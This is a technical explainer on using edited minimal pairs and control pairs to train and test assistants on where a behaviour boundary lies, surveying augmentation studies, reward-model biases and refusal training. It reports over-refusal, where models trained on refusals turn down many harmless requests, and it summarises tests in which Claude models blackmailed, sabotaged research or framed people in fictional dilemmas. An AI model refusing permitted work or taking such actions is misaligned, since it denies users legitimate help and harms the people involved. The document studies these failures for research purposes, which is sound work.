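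Evidence is mixed on whether choosing a model from another company helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with 0.40 among Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different providers. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were right about two thirds of the time, so many of the extra disagreements would be the small models' errors.

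Disagreement is still worth following up. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence, but disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. In one case it reports, a second model, tried only to save money, disagreed with the first on one item and exposed a wrong translation that had already passed the checks.

Finding shared mistakes also requires labelling some cases on which the readers agree. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend a small trusted set of examples. The 60 pairs in the invented example serve this purpose because people labelled them. The developer can add edited seeds on which both readers gave the same answer, preferably ones written by someone who has not seen the list of features.

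## How edited pairs change what a model learns

Labelled pairs can be used for training as well as testing. Adding them to the training data, which is called counterfactual augmentation, can remove the correlation between an incidental feature and the answer.

Suppose again that, of the errors in the twelve seeds, the six worth mentioning are all wrong numbers and the six harmless ones are all misspellings. The developer copies each seed and edits the copy so that nobody relies on the wrong number, or so that the misspelling matters.

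| Training set | Wrong numbers: mention / leave alone | Misspellings: mention / leave alone | Correlation of error type with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve seeds | 6 / 0 | 0 / 6 | 1 |
| Seeds plus edited copies of the wrong-number seeds | 6 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 0.5 |
| Seeds plus edited copies of all twelve | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 0 |

The effect on the user's work still predicts every answer in all three sets. In the third set, a model that relies on the type of error gets half the cases wrong, so training pushes it towards a different cue. The developer should vary the reasons why nobody relies on the number, so that the model doesn't learn a phrase such as "practice data" as that cue.

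### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to revise 2,500 film reviews by reversing each verdict, keeping the text coherent and changing nothing else. A negative review of a horror film, for example, became a positive review of the same film. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. When the original and revised reviews were combined, each word appeared about equally often with both verdicts, and classifiers trained on the combined set did not rely on either word.

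The table compares training sets of the same size. BERT is a small language model from 2018.

| Training set | Linear classifier, original / revised reviews | BERT, original / revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The gain on revised reviews is unsurprising, since the second training set contains reviews of that kind. Results on other material (Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets) are better evidence. There, the combined set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, and BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points.

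They also edited examples of *natural language inference*, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. A classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, but after training on 8,300 original examples it was right 60% of the time. When it was trained on a mix of original and edited examples of the same total size, its accuracy fell to 44%, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different answers.

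In one of their checks, BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77% of the time. If every edited copy in a training set calls for silence, a model could therefore learn to stay silent whenever a request looks edited. Editing in both directions, as in the last row of the first table, removes that shortcut.

### Why a model uses the wrong feature at all

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation based on a linear model. Applied to the assistant, let *z* be the kind of document, *x*₁ how much the error matters, *x*₂ how numerical the error is, and *y* how strong the case for mentioning it is. Financial documents tend to have high values of both *x*₁ and *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects *y*:

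*x*₁ = *z* + noise, *x*₂ = *z* + noise, *y* = *x*₁ + noise.

A model that sees *x*₁ exactly gives *x*₂ no weight. But suppose it sees *x*₁ with extra noise of variance *v*, because consequences are harder to read from a text than the type of error. If all the other variances are 1, the best weights are

*w*₁ = 3/(3 + 2*v*) and *w*₂ = *v*/(3 + 2*v*).

With *v* = 1 these weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and with *v* = 10 they are 0.13 and 0.43. A model can therefore rely on an incidental feature simply because it is easier to detect. Editing sets *x*₁ independently of *z*, so *x*₂ then carries no information about *y* and its weight is zero for any *v*.

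Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea by replacing words with noise. When they replaced the passages that people had identified as deciding a film review's verdict, a linear classifier's accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp. When they replaced the other words, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% outside that domain. The inference results support the idea less clearly, because noise in the other words also lowered accuracy on outside data, though by much less than noise in the deciding passages. They call their analysis speculative because real text does not come divided into separate features.

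### The same number of new examples did as well

Writing an edited copy takes time that could go into writing a new example. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared edited copies with new examples using the same inference data. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on either a mix of 8,300 original and edited examples or 8,300 unedited ones, and tested it on inference examples from other kinds of text. The model trained on the mix did no better than the one trained on unedited examples. It did do better than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but no more than the same number of new examples.

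Part of the reason may be that the augmented set was less varied. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set, because an edited copy repeats most of its original.

The edits also made one fault worse. When Huang and colleagues added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the right answer, the model trained on the augmented set did worse than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. They suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction.

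Joshi and He (2021) confirmed this suspicion in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Adding the edited examples raised the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word, probably because many editors inserted "not" as an easy way to turn a true statement into a contradiction. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 56% after training on the augmented data and 63% after training on ordinary data.

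### When edits cover only some deciding features

Joshi and He also prove that augmentation can be worse than no augmentation. In their model, each case has a label *y* of +1 or −1. Its deciding features are normally distributed around *yμ*ᵣ and its incidental features around *yμ*ₛ. All variances are 1, and *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₛ both have length 1, so the two groups of features are equally informative.

**No edits.** Least squares cannot tell the groups apart and gives them the weights *μ*ᵣ/3 and *μ*ₛ/3. The ideal weights are *μ*ᵣ/2 and zero.

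A complete edit moves the deciding features by −2*yμ*ᵣ, to the average for the opposite label, and reverses the label. The incidental features don't change, so across the originals and edited copies they are equally associated with both labels. The model's weight on them falls to zero, and the model becomes the ideal one.

**Incomplete edits.** If editors change only some of the deciding features, the ones they leave alone also become uncorrelated with the label, so the model learns to ignore them. It uses only the edited features, with weights *μ*₁/(1 + *m*), where *μ*₁ is the edited part of *μ*ᵣ and *m* = ‖*μ*₁‖² is its share of the deciding signal.

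The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's, on new cases where the incidental features no longer go with the label. It is 1/6 without edits and

(1 − *m*) / [2(1 + *m*)]

with incomplete ones.

| Share of the deciding signal that the edits cover | Error with edits | Error without edits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
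| 100% | 0 | 0.17 |

Augmentation therefore hurts when *m* is below 1/2. The published proposition puts the cutoff at about 0.767, but its proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited deciding features. Including that term gives the formula above. Narrow edits can do harm under either cutoff.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type, such as inserting words or changing a number, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. As a control, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary examples.

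| Type of edit in the test | Ordinary examples | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replacing single words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Changing a quantity | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Negation (only 80 cases) | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Adding more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 raised accuracy on outside data. The harm also mostly disappeared when edits were a small part of the training set. With 700 insertions among 7,000 examples, the model matched or beat the control on all six types. Mixing a few hundred pairs into a large expansion is therefore less risky than training on pairs alone.

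In this linear model, a big enough change to one deciding feature always outweighs the rest, so every edit reverses the label. This isn't true of behaviour specifications with exceptions. If a user has asked for no comments, making an error more serious may not change the right answer. A developer who discards that edit because it failed to produce a minimal pair also discards evidence for the exception. The edited example should go into the training set with "no comment" as the correct response.

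### How often an edit should change the answer

Some edits, then, should leave the answer unchanged. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) works out how many. It starts from the principle that no single word should reveal the answer in a language task, so both answers should be equally common among cases that contain a given word. This is too strict for a feature that should decide the answer, but it is a sensible standard for words like "accountant" or "practice".

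Real datasets depart from it because people prefer some combinations to others. Suppose the writer discards each case that has feature *i* and the less expected answer with probability *r*. The expected answer then makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining cases with that feature. This is half of them when *r* = 0 and all of them when *r* = 1, as with wrong numbers in the twelve seeds.

Editors then change these cases. Let *e* be the probability that an edit has changed feature *i*, and *s* the probability that it has changed the answer, both among edited cases that end up with the feature. The expected answer's share of those cases is

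[1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*),

which equals 1/2 exactly when

*r*(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*) = 0.

So either the original data had no bias, or every edit changes the feature, or edits change the answer half the time. Only the last is practical for ordinary words. The proof assumes that features and edits are independent. Gardner and colleagues say human editing cannot really achieve this, so they treat the result as a guideline.

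The condition also describes the edited cases on their own, and a developer will usually train on the originals too. With one copy per seed and *s* = 1/2, 75% of the wrong-number cases would still have "mention" as their answer. To reach 50%, every copy has to change the answer, as in the first table. With *k* copies of each seed, and the incidental feature left alone, the right rate is

*s* = (*k* + 1)/(2*k*).

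Each contrast set, counting the pivot, should contain as many cases with one answer as with the other. For a pivot with five edited copies, this means three of the copies should have the opposite answer to the pivot.

A developer can also choose edits by looking for words or phrases that are suspiciously tied to one label. *Competency Problems* tests whether a word appears with one label more often than chance would explain, given the word's frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) takes the two-word phrases most closely tied to a label and has a language model write counterfactuals that contain them, so that each phrase appears with conflicting labels.

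### Editors who guess one context

Control pairs can teach a model to ignore an incidental feature, provided the editor varies it widely enough. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show how an editor can miss some of the variation. Their example is a classifier that labels product reviews as helpful or unhelpful. The label should not depend on whether the reviewer liked the product.

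Suppose 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. A sarcastic reviewer writes in a positive tone about a product they dislike and in a neutral tone about one they like. An editor who sees a positive review will assume the reviewer is straightforward and liked the product, and will write a negative version with the same content. If the reviewer was sarcastic, the right counterfactual has a neutral tone, but the editor never writes it. The classifier therefore learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but may still treat neutral ones differently.

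Mouli and colleagues prove that when editors guess the most likely context, a model never learns to ignore more than it would if they considered every context, and sometimes learns to ignore less. For instance, an editor who assumes the tax sheet is an Excel file may vary its columns and colours but never write a version pasted into the chat as plain text. They propose giving editors several plausible contexts. The theorem does not show how often this problem matters in practice, but listing contexts takes little effort.

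### Minimal edits or richer ones

If minimal edits make a training set repetitive, a model might learn more from looser ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used versions of GPT-2 that favoured one sentiment to write new sentences for film reviews. Each new sentence had to reuse the main concepts of the original, such as "movie" and "plot devices", but could otherwise change freely. One variant also kept the longest neutral opening of the original.

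They trained RoBERTa on sets of 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them counterfactuals. "Word swaps" here are replacements of sentiment words with their opposites.

| Source of the counterfactuals | Human-written contrast sets | Twitter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Automatic word swaps | 89.4% | 77.6% | 91.0% |
| Richer edits that keep the neutral opening | 90.0% | 78.7% | 91.9% |
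| Human minimal edits | 92.8% | 80.3% | 91.9% |

The richer edits beat the word swaps, but human minimal edits did as well as the richer edits or better on all three tests. Among the richer edits, those closer to the original usually worked better, and results got worse when the edits no longer had to reuse the original's concepts. So automatic minimal edits may do poorly more because they are clumsy than because they are small. For example, one word swap changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" in "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast", but the review was positive both before and after the change.

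The richer edits also had a serious fault. In a check of 50, only about half of those that kept the neutral opening changed the sentiment. A film-review classifier evidently worked despite these errors, but wrong labels at the boundary would defeat the purpose of training on pairs. For a behaviour specification, a reasonable compromise is to change one fact, let the wording around it vary enough to sound natural, and have a person confirm the answer. Tests should keep the strict version, because a failure is much easier to interpret when only one fact has changed.

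### What later work with larger models found

Language models with billions of parameters still pick up incidental features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Reward models score responses so that developers can train an assistant towards higher scores. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two responses used a list, people had chosen that one 65.5% of the time.

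The researchers rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing little else. The preferences of the reward models and three commercial models used as judges went against the human majority in an average of 39.4% of comparisons. Fine-tuning reward models on pairs that marked the padded or flattering version as worse reduced the average modestly, to 32.5%, with no overall loss on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

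Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined edits that change the right answer with edits that don't. Gemini 2.0 Flash made responses better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learned to prefer the better one. But an edit that improves accuracy often makes a response longer as well, so the model could learn to reward length. The researchers therefore also attached the same two responses to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so the longer one no longer deserves a higher score. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training penalty for a tie is

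−½[log *σ*(Δ) + log *σ*(−Δ)],

where *σ* is the logistic function. The penalty is smallest when Δ is zero.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, and accuracy on its safety questions rose from 77.5% to 87.1%. Every version with ties did better on average than the version with only answer-changing edits. This is the best evidence here for training on control pairs as well as minimal pairs. It is harder to find an equivalent of the unrelated question for the tax sheet, but the developer can check whether the edited requests are consistently longer than the originals and, if they are, add control pairs that are longer too.

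Varied examples may also help with incidental features that nobody listed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models on examples of many different misleading correlations, and the models improved on correlations they had not seen. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell, but mixing ordinary examples into the training set recovered much of the loss.

### Which conclusions carry over

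The counting argument applies to a model of any size. If a word appears equally often with both answers, relying on that word alone cannot help a model fit the data. The warning about narrow edits probably applies to large models too, though perhaps less strongly. A large model has already learned many reasons why an error might matter, and training on a few hundred edits about practice data is unlikely to erase the others.

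The size of the benefit is much less certain. In Joshi and He's experiments, augmented data gave BERT about the same accuracy on outside inference data as ordinary examples did (60.2% against 59.7%), but gave the better-trained RoBERTa lower accuracy (70.0% against 73.8%). A stronger model may learn from ordinary examples much of what the edits were meant to teach. But *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) traces failures of large language models on unfamiliar data to correlations acquired in pre-training, so a developer cannot assume that scale removes the problem.

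The comparison with RoBERTa also used general inference data, where ordinary examples are plentiful and varied. An expansion of twelve seeds may have almost no cases near the boundary, so edited pairs may add more there. The fair control is the one Huang and colleagues used, with the same number of new cases in place of the edited copies and the same amount of human checking for both.

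## Training on boundary pairs: gains and costs

Most experiments on edited pairs trained classifiers or reward models. Assistants raise a further problem, because training on one side of a boundary can change their behaviour on the other. In the best-studied example, a model that learns to refuse one kind of request often starts refusing harmless requests that resemble it.

### Refusing political manipulation

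In *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026), researchers at Multiverse Computing tried to teach a model a boundary within a single topic. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. In one pair about the Australian Border Force, the harmless request is to explain the agency's role in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Some organisations would want their assistant to write that argument, and the researchers treat where to draw the line as each organisation's choice.

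They first generated about 40,000 requests that the model should refuse, varying the subtopic, the length and the kind of person asking. They then told the model to refuse each one, and kept a response only if a second model, WildGuard, classified it as a refusal. With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) produced no accepted refusal and were dropped. Retries with stronger instructions cut that number to 79 (0.20%). The 8,009 requests were probably not a random sample, because the model had failed to refuse them even when told to.

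After four passes through the retried data, with no benign examples, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Political requests refused, of those it should refuse | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses on three general safety tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The first two rows look like a success, but the third suggests that the model mostly became readier to refuse.

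### Why refusals spread

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the harmless parts of harmful requests. One of the paper's training requests asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model that learns to refuse it may also learn to refuse harmless requests that mention filing cabinets or begin "explain the steps".

GPT-4o rewrote each training request to remove only the harmful part, so the filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving documents legally. After training on refusals alone, a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused all of these harmless versions. It still refused 71% of them when benign examples made up four fifths of the training weight.

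Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as training data. The table shows refusals on Koala, a set of ordinary requests, and compliance on SorryBench, a set of harmful ones.

| Benign examples in the training set | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training at all | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests | 21.1% | 8.0% |
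| Looser versions, with one detail dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Very loose versions | 60.3% | 4.2% |

On the harmless side, 248 close examples did better than about 90 times as many general ones, and most of the benefit disappeared when the examples were looser. The close examples also made the model answer more harmful requests. The exact rates are less certain because a program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

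### A separate loss for each side

The Multiverse researchers trained the two sides differently. For a harmful request *x* with an accepted refusal *y*, they used the ordinary *cross-entropy* loss,

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y* before *t*),

which falls as the model gives each successive token of the refusal a higher probability.

For a benign request, they compared the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. If *p*₀(*v*) is the probability that the copy gives to *v* as the next token, the loss at each position is

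Σᵥ *p*₀(*v*) log [*p*₀(*v*) / *p*(*v*)].

This is the *forward KL divergence*. Suppose the original model would begin an answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1. If training on refusals has changed these to 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55 with natural logarithms. The loss is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

The benign side therefore only preserves the model's old behaviour while the refusal loss changes the rest. That works well if the original model already handles the benign side correctly, as Qwen3-8B mostly did. It would not suit the practice-data sheet if the original assistant comments on every wrong number, because the benign-side loss would preserve those comments. The developer would then have to train on the correct response directly.

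### What the benign halves changed

In a separate comparison, the researchers added 4,986 benign requests to the single-attempt refusal data, each written by a model as the harmless counterpart of a harmful training request. They tested on 1,539 held-out pairs. The last three rows come from applying the formulas for discriminability, response bias and the limits on consistency to the published rates.

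| | Without the benign halves | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Discriminability, *d′* | 1.84 | 2.89 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.48 | 0.29 |
| Possible range of contrast consistency | 59–67% | 84–88% |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and answered 64 more harmful ones. Its threshold moved towards answering, but it also got much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Changing a system prompt usually only moves the threshold.

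The improvement did not carry over to every test of over-refusal. In another comparison, Qwen3-8B still refused 53.0% of the harmless halves after training on a set that included 5,000 general benign examples. Adding benign halves to the set cut this to 4.6%, but over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. A developer who ran only XSTest would have missed the improvement. Other data, including 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, did lower over-refusal on XSTest.

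### How far to trust the result

The 29-point drop in over-refusal is too large for most doubts about measurement to explain. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave over-refusal rates up to 6.5 points apart. The drop in refusals of harmful requests is less certain, because it was 4.2 points and the two runs differed by up to 3.1. But these refusals also fell by 2.9 points in the other comparison, and by 4.4 when the researchers repeated that comparison with a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. That model's refusal rate on the harmless halves of the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%.

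It is less clear what the model learned. All the results concern politics; the researchers also built a religion dataset but have not tested it. The held-out pairs came from an earlier collection of prompts, but the same generator produced both the training and held-out pairs, and nobody completed a check for near-duplicates between them. The researchers also used WildGuard both to select the training refusals and to grade the test.

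The pairs are not minimal either. In the two published examples, the harmless request is a question beginning with "What", while the harmful one begins with "Advocate" or "Write a compelling argument". A model could get both pairs right by refusing commands and answering questions. One of the harmless questions refers to a military coup in Pakistan in 2019, although the country's last coup was in 1999. This error may not affect the refusal label, but a person reading the pairs would probably have caught it.

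The comparison also lacks Huang and colleagues' control for the number of training examples. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* by training a Llama 3.1 model on 2,400 examples each time.

| Training examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful requests | 97.9% | 43.5% |
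| 2,400 harmless requests that sound harmful | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| 1,200 of each | 95.6% | 72.3% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests lowered performance by 2.3 points on one side of the boundary and raised it by 28.8 on the other, so the benefit did not come from having more data. The experiment supports training on both sides of the boundary, but it does not show that matched requests work better than unmatched ones, because the two halves of the dataset came from different sources and do not form pairs. Xue and colleagues' results with looser versions are better evidence for matching.

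### Pairs of prompts and pairs of responses

A "pair" in work on specifications can also mean one request with two responses. Wang and colleagues built their SpecAlign data this way in June 2026. The violating response comes from their automated search for violations, and the compliant one from the model they are training, with the rules in its prompt. They then used *direct preference optimisation*. For a request with a better response *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻, its loss is

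−log *σ*(*β*[log (*p*(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁺)) − log (*p*(*y*⁻)/*p*₀(*y*⁻))]),

where *p*₀ is again the original model and *β* sets how strongly the training holds on to it. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one.

Wang and colleagues measured compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, with a separate test for each of ten small specifications. These are the averages.

| Model | Before | After |
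|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance improved in all 30 combinations of model and specification. Over-refusal on XSTest also mostly fell, probably because some rules require the model to be helpful, so an unhelpful response can be the violating one.

Wang and colleagues' XSTest rates are not comparable with those in *Safety for Whom?*, from Multiverse Computing. Untrained Qwen3-8B refused 50.85% of the safe prompts in Wang and colleagues' study and 2% in Multiverse Computing's. The two studies used different graders, and all of Wang and colleagues' XSTest rates for this model are multiples of 1/59, which suggests they used only 59 prompts.

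The two kinds of pair teach different things. In a response pair for the tax sheet, the better response might mention the wrong rate while the worse one silently corrects the column. This pair shows the assistant *how* to handle the error, which it would have to infer from two requests with one good response each. But the pair doesn't show when to stay silent, so an assistant that mentioned every error in every document would fully satisfy it.

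A little algebra shows what a second request adds. Let the assistant's log-odds of mentioning the rate be *a* + *b* when the error matters and *a* − *b* when it doesn't. Then *a* is its general readiness to speak up, and *b* is how much the consequences affect its decision. A response pair that favours mentioning the rate on the tax sheet pushes *a* + *b* up, which the assistant can achieve just by raising *a*. A response pair that favours silence on the practice-data copy pushes *a* − *b* down. If the two pushes are equally strong, their combined effect is on

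(*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*.

The general readiness cancels, and only sensitivity to the consequences helps.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a similar cancellation in reinforcement learning. A reward model gave identical responses higher scores under the white or male version of a prompt. This did not affect training with GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt, because all of those responses got the same bonus. But the reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the version of the prompt they answered, and that did affect training.

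A developer can combine both kinds by writing one good response for each prompt in a pair and using that response as the bad one for the other prompt. For the tax sheet, one response would be the sorted rows with a sentence about the rate, and the other would be the sorted rows alone. The assistant is then trained on the same two responses for both prompts, with the preference reversed between them, so neither length nor tone predicts which response is better. The developer can also include response pairs about the manner of the correction.

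### Learning the rule or learning the test

A model can improve on held-out pairs because it has learned the rule or because it has learned what such pairs look like. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this problem in May 2026 with fictional dilemmas instead of pairs. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They tried several kinds of training data.

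| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an assistant turning down an opportunity very like the ones in the tests, and the rate still fell only from 22% to 15%. For the next two rows, they added instructions such as being open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, generated the responses, and removed the instructions before training. The responses were then more likely to explain the ethics of the choice. (The explanations were in the visible response, not in a hidden chain of thought.)

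Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment, even though its training data was much less similar to the tests.

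The evidence that reasons help on the tests is fairly clean, since the scenarios were of the same kind and the result held when the datasets had equal numbers of transcripts. The evidence that reasons help beyond those tests is weaker, because the advice data differed in several ways at once, including who faced the dilemma and how carefully Claude had revised the responses. All the evidence comes from one company's models and its own tests.

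Adding reasons to the tax sheet examples is awkward in one of the two cases. When the accountant will rely on the rate, the assistant can give that as its reason for mentioning it. But on the practice data the assistant should say nothing about the wrong rate, so it can't explain why the error doesn't matter. The developer could instead put the reasons in separate examples, perhaps with a manager asking which mistakes in a trainee's practice work are worth raising. These would be the equivalent of the advice data, and the original pairs could then test whether the principle carries over.

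### Splitting pairs between training and testing

Any pair used for training should stay out of the test, but splitting the pairs at random does little to separate the two sets. Suppose a developer makes five edits to each of twelve seeds, giving 60 pairs, and randomly picks 30 for training. About 95% of the test pairs will then share a seed with at least one training pair. An assistant that has memorised the right response to several versions of the tax sheet may pass on another version without having learned anything general.

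A better split holds back whole pivots and a whole feature.

| Pairs | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pivots, four features | 32 | Training |
| Four other pivots, the same four features | 16 | Tests familiar features in new material |
| The eight training pivots, the fifth feature | 8 | Tests a new feature in familiar material |
| Four other pivots, the fifth feature | 4 | Tests both at once |

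The developer should run the test pairs before training as well as after. If results on the fifth feature get worse, the training may have taught the assistant to ignore it, as the theory of augmentation predicts for incomplete edits. The last group is the most demanding test, but four pairs are far too few, so the developer should spend any extra writing time on that group first.

The training pairs and test pairs should have different authors too. An author, whether a person or a model, who marks every harmless sheet as "practice data" will do so in both sets. If a model wrote the training pairs, people, or at least a different model, should write the test pairs. Training and testing should also use different graders. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B to score training data, and had each one evaluate only the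 models trained on the other's scores, so that a model could not do well just by learning one grader's quirks.

Test pairs can also leak into training through the developer's choices. The Multiverse researchers saved a copy of the model after each pass through the data, for up to twelve passes, and found that later copies often refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe responses. A developer who uses the test pairs to choose the best of these copies has tuned the model to those pairs. The developer can use a third, smaller set of pairs to choose instead.

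The final results should include separate scores for harmful and harmless requests. Average accuracy on the political pairs rose from 79.5% to 91.8%, which hides the drop in accuracy on the harmful requests. Whether that drop was acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common each kind of request is. If harmful and harmless requests near the line are equally common, the training is worthwhile as long as answering one harmful request is less than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If the harmless requests are 20 times as common, that limit rises to about 138 times. An organisation needs both scores to make this calculation.
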